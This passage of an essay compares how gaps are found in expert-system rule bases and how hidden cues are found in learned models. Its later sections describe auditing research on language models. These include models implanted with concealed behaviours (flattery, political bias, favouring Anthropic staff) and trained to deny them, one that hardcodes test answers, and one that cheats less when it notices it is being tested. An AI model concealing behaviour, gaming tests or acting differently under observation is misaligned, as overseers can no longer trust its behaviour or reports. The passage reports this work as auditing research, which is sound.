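Preece and Shinghal's own program, COVER, saved time by combining only facts that the existing rules connect. It also tried small combinations first and skipped any larger combination that contained a gap it had already found. The first shortcut can make COVER miss gaps. No rule in the pump monitor mentions both pressure and temperature, so COVER would not check the combination that reveals the half-blocked inlet. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such checkers. They can inspect the existing rules, but they have no information about the world those rules describe.

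Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five finished systems. Three were in regular use: TAPES, which selected products for 3M; DISPLAN, which planned patients' care for the UK health service; and DMS1, which diagnosed equipment faults for Bell Canada. The other two were demonstration systems, one for neurological diagnosis and one for monitoring faults in a NASA backpack. The developers had already tested all five to their own satisfaction, typically on many real and invented cases, and delivered them. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* summarises the results for four of them.

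| System | Size (rules and other objects) | Redundant knowledge | Conflicts | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA fault monitor | 170 | 10 | None | None |
| TAPES | 230 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | 405 | 5 | 40 | 17 |
| DMS1 | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | None |

Two systems that people were relying on therefore had gaps that ordinary testing had missed. The counts in the table probably leave out reports that turned out to be harmless, because DMS1 has none in the last column, yet Preece and Shinghal reproduce a missing-rule report for it. COVER had found no rule for a case in which the user answered no when asked whether a fuse had blown, but yes to a later question about replacing it. A user who answered no to the first question would have no reason to investigate the second, so the case could not arise. COVER could not rule it out because that required knowing the order of the questions.

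The designers had left out other "missing rules" on purpose because the right response in those situations was to do nothing, as with the healthy pump. Preece and Shinghal list missing rules among the three kinds of warning least likely to point to a real error. Their most useful checks were also the fastest, taking seconds on every system. These checks looked for simple breaks in the rule base, such as a condition that no input or other rule could ever satisfy.

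People also seem to be rather poor at finding faults by reading rules, which counts against Claim 3. Preece cites a survey in which developers of business systems named human inspection as their most common way of checking, and calls it arguably the least reliable. In an experiment, the American firm SAIC planted faults in two expert systems for nuclear power and asked developers and nuclear specialists to find them. Software that checks rules helped both groups significantly.

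Running the system on test cases may work better still. When researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system, a checking program found 19 to 38 percent of them, depending on the stage of development at which the faults had entered. Test cases chosen by hand, using two different methods, found 54 to 92 percent. The comparison favors testing, however, because the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is seldom true in industry. The program also only compared pairs of rules for conflicts and redundancy, and didn't look for missing rules.

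### Faults that a complete rule base can contain

A rule base passes Preece and Shinghal's test if every permissible input leads to some goal, even a wrong one. The easiest way to pass is to add a default rule. If the pump monitor defaults to "schedule routine service in 30 days", the checker reports no missing rules, even for the half-blocked inlet. The Arkansas home-care formula would also have passed, since every path through it ended in a number of hours.

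The ONCOCIN checker also counted defaults as coverage. In C3 and C7 the only matching rule was the default, which raised the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre of body surface. C3 is a first cycle, so there may be no previous dose to raise, but the checker did not flag this because the default matched.

Another table in the same paper, for the drug DTIC, is more worrying. The dose depends on the patient's white blood cell count. One rule sets it at 25 percent for counts from 1,500 up to 2,000, and another sets it at 50 percent for the next band up. The default is 100 percent, evidently the full dose. As printed, a count below 1,500 matches neither rule and gets the default, although these patients have the least protection against infection. The checker found no problems. Some other part of ONCOCIN presumably postponed treatment for a count that low, but a physician could not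 tell that from this table alone.

A missing exception passes the test for a similar reason. During the planned shutdown, the pressure rule matches and the monitor reports a fault, so the checker counts the case as covered. One of the other checks sometimes reveals the omission. For example, if somebody has also written a rule that zero pressure is normal during maintenance, the two rules conflict, and the checker reports the conflict as it did for C6.

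Preece and colleagues point out that redundancy can also be a clue. Suppose one rule reports a fault when the pressure is low and the pump is running, and another reports the same fault whenever the pressure is low. The first rule adds nothing, probably because the second lacks the condition that the pump is running. Both clues depend on somebody having written the exception into the rule base.

A missing variable leaves no such clue. The table has no column for vibration, so it has no separate row for the shaking pump.

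Another approach is to watch for unfamiliar cases instead of trying to cover every combination. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes systems that warn the user whenever a case differs from their past cases, so that nobody has to write rules for combinations that hardly ever occur. In the pump room, such a system would probably give a warning at the first planned shutdown, when the pressure reading fell to zero for the first time, but it would not help with the shaking pump. This approach also makes a rule-based system's operating envelope depend partly on its past cases, as a learned system's does, and a person can't find out what those cases were by reading the rules.

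### NASA's backpack monitor

The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly freely outside a spacecraft. Two control units, A and B, shared the thrusters, and if one failed, the other could run the backpack alone in a backup mode. Astronauts had to diagnose such failures themselves, and a prototype expert system of 104 rules was meant to do it for them. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) tried to establish whether the system worked.

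Most of the rules, 73 of them, described which thrusters should fire for each command. If the astronaut commanded a positive pitch, for example, unit A should fire two particular thrusters and no others. Under the corresponding rule, unit A had failed if either of those thrusters was off or any other was on. No rule described a correct response. Instead, the monitor relied on negation as failure, so a unit passed when none of the fault rules matched.

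When the monitor found a fault, it was supposed to test both units in backup mode, starting with the suspect one, and then choose a unit that had passed. If both passed, it would choose the one that had not shown the original fault. If neither passed, it would call for help.

After "an exhaustive study" of the rules, Rushby and Crow still could not explain the monitor's behaviour. The rule that put unit A under suspicion also satisfied the conditions of the rule that declared unit A good. As far as they could tell from the rules, the monitor could clear unit A before testing it. But when they ran the program, it correctly detected bad units.

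They found the explanation by experiment. At several points, a test rule and a rule declaring a unit good both matched and had equal priority. CLIPS, the language the monitor was written in, ran whichever rule came earlier in the file, which happened to be the test rule. If the test rule found a fault, it changed the recorded facts so that the rule declaring the unit good no longer matched. The CLIPS manual included a warning that this order was not guaranteed.

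To confirm this, Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules above the test rules and ran both versions with a unit A that was faulty in both modes.

| Step | Original order | Recovery rules first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the fault in unit A | Finds the fault in unit A |
| 2 | Puts unit A under suspicion | Puts unit A under suspicion |
| 3 | Tests unit A in backup mode and finds a fault | Declares unit A good |
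| 4 | Declares unit A bad | Declares unit B good |
| 5 | Reports the failure of unit A | |

The reordered monitor passed a faulty unit without testing it, although the wording of the rules had not changed. This is a serious problem for Claim 3, because working out the monitor's operating envelope required knowing the rules, their order in the file and an undocumented behavior of one version of CLIPS. A completeness check would not have helped, because Preece and Shinghal define missing rules by the logical content of the rule base, which is the same in both orderings, and leave out the procedure that runs it.

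Rushby and Crow also found an omission that caused a silent failure with the rules in their original order. The monitor's builders had assumed that only one command would be active at a time, whether from the hand control for movement, the hand control for rotation or the gyroscopes that held the astronaut steady. But the backpack accepted several at once, and an astronaut might well want to move forward while turning. Each test rule required all the other commands to be zero, so when two commands were active, no test rule matched and the monitor reported normal operation whatever the thrusters were doing.

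When no command was active, the monitor went into an endless loop, even if a thruster was firing by itself. This is a serious fault during a spacewalk, but nobody would mistake the loop for a report that nothing was wrong.

Rushby and Crow found these faults by running programs as well as reading them. They sorted the possible inputs into eleven classes and tried thousands of generated cases. The monitor went wrong in four classes: no command, several commands, and two in which it reported a joint failure of both units before it had finished testing them. They also rewrote the main part of the monitor in about 100 lines of BASIC, compared with 1,467 lines in the original. Experiments with the short version helped them see how narrow the assumption about commands was.

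COVER, by contrast, reported no missing rules in this monitor. Preece and Shinghal don't discuss the case of several commands. If the person running COVER had declared that case impossible, as the builders assumed, the program would have skipped it, just as it skips other combinations declared impossible, such as a pregnant male.

Rushby and Crow did find other mistakes by reading the rules. Four rules for testing the response to a roll applied only when the automatic steadying system was off, but they should have applied when it was on. COVER also found this mistake, at least in the one rule that Preece and Shinghal print, because somebody had declared that the steadying system could not be off while the gyroscopes were in use. One wrong word meant that the rule could never match, just as if it had been left out, and a unit that fired the wrong thrusters in that roll would have passed.

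The monitor was only a demonstration, and its builders had not tested it exhaustively. They and NASA handed over the code knowing that the analysis might criticize it. Rushby and Crow largely blame the choice of task. Testing one unit, then the other, then switching is a fixed procedure, which an ordinary program expresses more clearly than a set of rules. They also blame CLIPS, which had no convenient way to write a test once and reuse it, so the builders wrote dozens of nearly identical rules by hand. Rushby and Crow say that the order in which rules run usually matters little in more suitable tasks.

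Preece doubts that the study is reliable evidence about checking methods, because it used real faults instead of planted ones, which left no way to control the results. That objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding about several commands, which is another exception to Claim 2. We can't tell from a single unsuitable prototype how often such failures happen.

Bell Canada's DMS1, which was in regular use, depended on rule order as the prototype did. It had one rule for when four particular warning lamps were lit and a more general rule for when three of those four were lit. Technicians were supposed to replace one more circuit card for four lamps than for three. When all four were lit, both rules matched, and the advice was right only because the four-lamp rule came first in the file. The builders could have added "and the fourth lamp is off" to the general rule, but they decided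 against it because it would have made the rules more complicated. As a result, anyone who later rearranged the file could have caused technicians to leave a faulty card in place.

Rushby and Crow suggested giving CLIPS a testing mode that chooses at random between equally ranked rules. If the same case then got different answers on different runs, a tester would know that the order of the rules mattered, even if they hadn't thought to check.

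## Searching a learned system for unknown wrong cues

A program can check a rule base for completeness by combining the conditions listed in it, but a neural network contains no such list. An examiner who suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital tag can test this, perhaps in an afternoon, by changing the tag on some X-rays and seeing whether the answers change. Without a suspected cue, the examiner has to search everything in the images that could have accompanied the disease in the training data, including differences too faint for people to notice. Claim 4 therefore depends mostly on how well examiners can find cues that nobody suspected.

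### The spurious score of a suspected cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, devised a measurement for the easier task. The examiner picks a cue and the class it seems to point to, which is class j in the formula below. They collect inputs that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some other class, add the cue to each one, and count how often the prediction switches to j:

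spurious score = P(prediction with the cue is j | prediction without the cue is not j)

For the invented pneumonia classifier, with s = 1.73x₁ + 2.94x₂, adding the cue means replacing the tag with one from the lung hospital, which changes x₂ from −1 to 1. If the patient has no cloudy patch, s rises from −4.67 to 1.21. If the patient has one, s rises from −1.21 to 4.67. The answer switches from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" in both cases, so the spurious score is 1.

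If we exchange the two weights, the patch counts for more than the tag. For a patient without a patch, the new tag then raises s from −4.67 to −1.21. The predicted chance of pneumonia rises from 1 to 23 percent, but the answer is still "no pneumonia", and the spurious score is 0. A model can therefore have a low spurious score and still give the cue a lot of weight.

Adebayo and colleagues used the score to build test cases with known faults. They planted one of three cues in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays (used to judge the age of a child's bones), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score for a planted cue was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

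### Explanation methods and 200 participants

They then asked whether common ways of explaining a model would reveal the fault to someone who had no idea what it was. They tested methods from three families:

- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the answer.
- Concept activation measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user has defined with examples. The version in the study was TCAV.
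- Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

Each of these methods gives only a partial view of a network that remains unreadable, whereas the graphs that exposed the asthma rule showed the whole basis for their model's answers.

The heat maps marked the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they often marked it when the model did not rely on it too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on faulty models and between 0.46 and 0.61 on sound ones. For dog photographs, they scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on faulty models and between 0.73 and 0.81 on sound ones, so a bright patch over the tag was almost no evidence that the model relied on it. Neither the heat maps nor TCAV detected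 the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it specifically.

In the part of the study closest to a real audit, the researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible wrong cues. The table gives the median ratings.

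| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who saw TCAV results and knew which cues to look for rejected the faulty model. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw none gave it a 4. So the explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for participants to reject the model, and the training examples raised as much doubt about the sound model.

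TCAV's success is of limited help in finding unknown cues, because TCAV can test only concepts that a user has defined. In the knee X-ray example that opens the paper, an engineer has no reason to suspect that the model she receives relies on a hospital tag. She would test medical concepts such as bone spurs and find nothing odd. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the ordinary concepts, they could not distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Heat maps have a similar weakness, since a heat map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag.

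### Information that people could not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed part of this conclusion. They suspected that the explanations contained the necessary information but people failed to see it, so they replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell if explanations from the remaining 60 came from a faulty or a sound model. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

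On simple drawn shapes, the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, and lists of influential training examples did best for every cue. Those lists still scored 0.71 to 0.86 on images that lacked the cue and belonged to a different class, in which a person would see nothing suspicious.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a defect in the earlier similarity measures. Heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, where a perfect explanation scores 1. The heat-map scores in Adebayo and colleagues' paper are therefore hard to interpret, but the ratings from the 200 participants don't depend on them.

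The two papers are compatible. The second classifier was trained on 140 models with the same planted cue, each labelled with the right answer. A hospital with one suspect model has no such collection, and couldn't build one without first knowing which cue to plant. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often cannot perceive the information, and call for techniques that would extract it.

### UNMASK and cues written as tests

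Researchers have since used language models to do much of the search. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model proposes possible cues, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A computer can then check each cue against thousands of examples, which it could not do with a vague description such as "the tone seems negative".

The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to add "not" or "never". In a balanced sample of 5,000 pairs, about 53 percent of those with a negation word in the second sentence were contradictions, compared with about 28 percent of the rest. The odds of a contradiction were nearly three times as high with a negation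 word.

The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of examples, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur but should not matter to the answer. For MNLI it proposed 625.
2. The program runs each test, has another language model check that the code matches its description, and removes duplicates. This left 172.
3. It looks for tests that go with a particular label in one part of the data, and keeps those that do so again in another part. From these it selected the top ten.
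4. It checks whether the classifier overuses the label. If "never" appears in a pair that is not a contradiction, for example, does the classifier predict a contradiction more often than usual?
5. It rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the right answer, and measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The fifth step tests whether the classifier uses a pattern found in the data. Suppose the first sentence is "The museum opens every day" and the second is "The museum never opens on Mondays". Changing the second to "The museum stays closed on Mondays" removes the negation word, but the sentences still contradict each other. A classifier that relied on the sentences' meaning would be about as confident as before. People checked 100 of the rewritten examples and found that the right answer was unchanged in 94.

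Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they trained on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of the cues. The falls in probability it lists appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the cues that only BERT used.

| Cue | Label it goes with | Odds ratio in the data | Fall in probability when removed | Relied on by |
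|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

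Both models learned from the same sentence pairs, so nobody could have predicted from the data alone that RoBERTa would ignore three cues that BERT used. Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same conclusion from the last row, where the strongest association in the data apparently had no effect on either model, but that example is less convincing. The fall of 7.4 points is larger than those for two cues that passed, so this cue must have failed because the result was not statistically significant. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, which left few examples to test.

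To check for false alarms, they also ran the search on film reviews. Words such as "worst" and "superb" correlated strongly with the labels, but none of the 13 cues they could test passed the fifth step. This is the right result, because a review is still negative if a rewrite replaces "worst" with another harsh word, so the classifier's answer should not change.

The search was less independent of earlier work than these results suggest. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier researchers had already established which cues each model used. The language model that proposed the candidate cues had very likely learned from papers about negation and word overlap in MNLI, so finding those cues again was not quite the same as finding unknown ones.

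Results on detecting toxic online comments are better evidence. The comments in the dataset are labeled for mentions of eight groups of people, but the search had no access to those labels. It still found cues for six of the groups, missing only "male" and "female". Removing words for race or ethnicity lowered the probability BERT gave that a comment was toxic by 46 to 52 percentage points. However, the rewriting often removed several cues at once, so any single cue may have had a smaller effect.

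Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on toxicity of any cue. Most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic. UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues had made the same point about X-rays, where only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether a mark is relevant.

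UNMASK also misses cues, such as topic or style, that nobody can write as a simple test. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and in one part of it they found 95 candidate cues, none of them significant. They could not tell whether that part was free of wrong cues or had cues that their tests could not express. ONCOCIN's checker had a similar limitation, because its tables had columns only for the conditions in its rules.

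### Cues in sounds, images and weights

Cues in sound and images need other methods. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a search for concepts that recur across explanations of a classifier's individual answers. The researchers planted five associations in training recordings, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The search clearly identified three of these cues but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as "a continuous sound". It raised no false alarms about classifiers that had learned no shortcut.

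For images, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the links between concepts inside a network and looks for concepts that the network relies on to recognize an object but that rarely appear with that object outside biased data. It reports finding wrong cues for freight cars and hummingbirds in a standard image model without anyone inspecting the pictures by hand.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for a wrong cue in how a model's weights change during fine-tuning. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the cue can be recovered from those changes alone. The proof doesn't cover cues that naturally occur with the task, as deserts do with camels, and many of the most troublesome cues are of this kind.

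### AuditBench

General-purpose language models are harder to search because they have no fixed set of labels that a cue could be correlated with. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors of such models on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

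They implanted each behaviour in two ways, either with sample conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, again in two ways. This produced four models for each of the 14 behaviours, 56 in total.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard because a real examiner would have to check all ten. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

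The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. A helper model writes many different openings and returns all the continuations to the auditor. Similar tools reached 53.2 percent by making the model write the user's side of the conversation and 51.6 percent by forcing it to begin its reply with particular words.

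Without the helper model, these three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor used them poorly. The auditor never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Tools that read or alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, did less well than the best prompting tools. Some turn activations into lists of concepts or short descriptions, and others alter them to make the model more candid. On the models easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with the tools. One tool meant to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3 percent, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the auditor followed the false leads.

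Reading the model's internals helped the auditor find some behaviours. One version of the model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user raised specific laws. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a tool that lists active concepts. Several of the listed concepts concerned government and regulation. Using text continuation with the helper model, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 runs.

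The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers most resembles a wrong cue, because the model's feedback depends on a fact about the user that is unrelated to the quality of the work. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this bias. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, it often wrote as someone who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it.

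In other runs, the auditor had the evidence but missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. A tool showed active concepts about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Readers of Caruana and colleagues' graphs can also miss a wrong cue that the graphs show.

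The 58 percent figure is an average over very different models. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it produces text much like those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a new model would not know which of these groups it resembles.

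### Behaviours that nobody implanted

AuditBench deliberately added its hidden behaviours through brief extra training, so they are not natural shortcuts. The auditor was also a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, address both points. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts and then tries to find the cause:

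1. The model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. A stronger model reads the answers and picks out something unexpected.
3. It edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. A separate judge decides how well the results support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, a shortcut no one had suspected beforehand. The investigation would cost about one or two dollars.

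Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internals. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the studied model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better ways of using the tools, without success. Weak auditors are therefore not the only reason such tools give disappointing results.

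Their explanation is that implanted behaviours are unusually easy to detect. Extra training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces of it in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is normally in the prompt. For Gemma's mistake, for example, a tool might report that "maximum", "minimum" and "range" were active, but anyone who had read the program would expect that. An explicit statement that the cue caused the behaviour appeared in one tool's outputs for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect.

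The experiment is limited because Opus was given a proposed cause to judge, which is closer to confirming a suspicion than to forming one. Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had supplied the idea, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

CHIVE would probably also miss a shortcut that gives the right answer on ordinary prompts, because it starts from answers that look strange to a reader. The pneumonia classifier relied on such a shortcut at its first two hospitals, where 95 percent of its answers were correct and the rest looked like ordinary mistakes.

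### Partial retraining as a test

An examiner may suspect a behaviour without having any idea what sets it off. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a test for this situation. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up from this weak training, and one without it should need more. The measure is

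R = (strength of the behaviour after partial training) / (strength after full training)

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, sometimes writes that it has run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but ordinary test prompts did not trigger it. With 5 percent of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. R was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had looked for but not found.

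That comparison alone can't rule out that false claims about code are easier to teach. A similar experiment with Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, is more persuasive because it includes other models. Gemma recovered nearly all of the behaviour with 15 to 25 percent of the trainable weights, and two similar models without the tendency did not.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on seven AuditBench models, all with the stronger training against confession. Using examples that were only related to each hidden behaviour, they could tell all seven from the original model, Qwen3-14B. But they had chosen models that showed their behaviours clearly, and they did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

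The share of weights that are free to change also has to be right, because no model learns the behaviour if too few are free, and every model learns it if all of them are. Even when the method works, it does not identify the prompt or cue that triggers the behaviour. Someone who used it on the model that favours Anthropic researchers might learn that the model was inclined to give undeserved praise, but would still have to find out who received it.

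A rule base treats a test case like any other unless someone has written a rule to tell them apart, but a language model may act differently when its prompt reveals that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was measuring its behaviour. More broadly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that tests before release point to a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

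## Predicting failures before use and repairing them afterwards

Predicting a failure can mean identifying the kind of case a system will get wrong, or estimating how often it will be wrong. An engineer who realises that a pump monitor will raise false alarms during planned shutdowns can write a rule to prevent them without knowing how many shutdowns there are in a year. A tester who finds two wrong answers in every hundred may not know what the errors have in common, and in that case can only decide whether the error rate is tolerable.

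### Can an examiner name omitted rules but not shortcuts?

Claim 4 is usually about naming. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a rule base lacks a rule for some combination of conditions, the gap leaves a trace in the rules. ONCOCIN's checker found two such gaps in an eight-row table.
2. If a learned system relies on a shortcut, its accuracy on data from the same source shows no trace of it.
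3. So, until conditions change, an examiner can find the missing combination but not the shortcut.

Completeness checks can find missing combinations of conditions in a rule base, but they can't find everything it omits. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, warn that these checks "cannot determine that there is complete knowledge in the system". If the rules leave out a variable, such as a pump's vibration, the rules themselves won't reveal the omission, just as a learned model's test score won't reveal that it relies on a spurious correlation.

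Experts cannot be relied on to fill in what the checker misses. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, describes how R1 was built. R1 was a rule-based program that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from about 400 components, and R1 added any essential parts they had forgotten and worked out where everything went. In April 1979 it had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. From its mistakes on harder orders, McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so in April it had only about a third of that number, and more omissions came to light later. The experts swore that they had supplied everything relevant to two parts of the task, but they had not.

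McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake. If this is true in other fields, builders find many omitted rules by running the program, much as they find faults in a learned system.

The second premise has strong support. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) states the general result that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data and still differ on which feature will keep predicting the answer. In the invented pneumonia example, nothing in the 4,000 X-rays shows that the hospital tag will stop predicting pneumonia at a third hospital and the cloudy patch will not. A person can guess this, but only by knowing what a hospital tag is.

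However, a classifier's errors can contain more information than its accuracy. The pneumonia classifier gets 200 of the 4,000 X-rays wrong, and the tag is misleading on all of them. Every pneumonia patient it misses has the general hospital's tag, and every one it catches has the lung hospital's. A developer who compared the missed patients with the ones it catches might notice the tag without having suspected it, but looking at the errors one at a time would show only ordinary mistakes.

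Alavi's procedure, MD-PEEL, automates this comparison. It collects images that a classifier gets wrong or barely gets right, and has other models describe how these differ from images it classifies confidently. It then edits the suspected feature and measures how much the classifier's scores change. On two standard image tests, it picked out the right kinds of edit from a library that contained them. When it had to generate the edits itself, classifiers retrained with them did better than ordinarily trained ones on five of six tests, but worse than those retrained with exact edits. The method needs some errors or doubtful answers to work from, and there might be none if a cue gave the right answer for every patient in the data.

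An examiner can also start from a list of shortcuts already found elsewhere. *MiMu* (2025) names watermarks, backgrounds and textures as common shortcuts in images, and overlapping words as a common shortcut in text. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites separate surveys of shortcuts in computer vision, medical images and language. A hospital about to buy an X-ray classifier can therefore test whether it relies on the tag, the scanner or marks on the image before using it on patients. The argument's conclusion does not hold for shortcuts that are already known.

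Such lists will always be incomplete. *MiMu* treats unknown shortcuts as an open problem, and no list would have included Gemma's reliance on variables called "max" and "min". Checklists for rule bases are incomplete too. A reviewer of medical rules can ask about commonly needed facts, such as allergies, age and pregnancy, and still not think of the fact that matters.

The argument holds only for gaps that a completeness check can find, in a rule base that already mentions all the relevant conditions. For any other fault, a person or program has to identify the missing feature. Learned systems have one small advantage here, because a shortcut must be somewhere in the input, where an examiner can look for it. A variable missing from a rule base is by definition absent from the input and could be any fact about the world.

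### What a run of clean tests proves

An examiner who can't name the failures can still estimate how common they are. Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently from the same mix. The chance that the system gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 percent:

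(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a system passes all of 3,000 tests, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.1 percent of cases. If the failure rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

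The derivation does not use any information about how the system works, so the bound is the same for a rule base and a neural network. But it depends on three things about the tests.

Someone who knows the right answers has to check the system's output, because a silent failure that nobody checks counts as a success. Checking can take a lot of expert time. When DEC tested R1 in late 1979, six experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48. At an hour per order, checking 3,000 orders would have taken the same six people well over a year.

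The tests must also be independent. A tester might write 30 versions of each of 100 questions. If the system gets either all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3 percent.

Finally, the test cases must come from the same mix that the system will meet in use. Suppose that 5 percent of real cases are of a kind the tests left out, and the system fails on all of them. The true failure rate could then be as high as 5.1 percent, and the clean run would not have revealed it. The pneumonia classifier's third hospital is a more extreme example, because the whole mix of cases changes.

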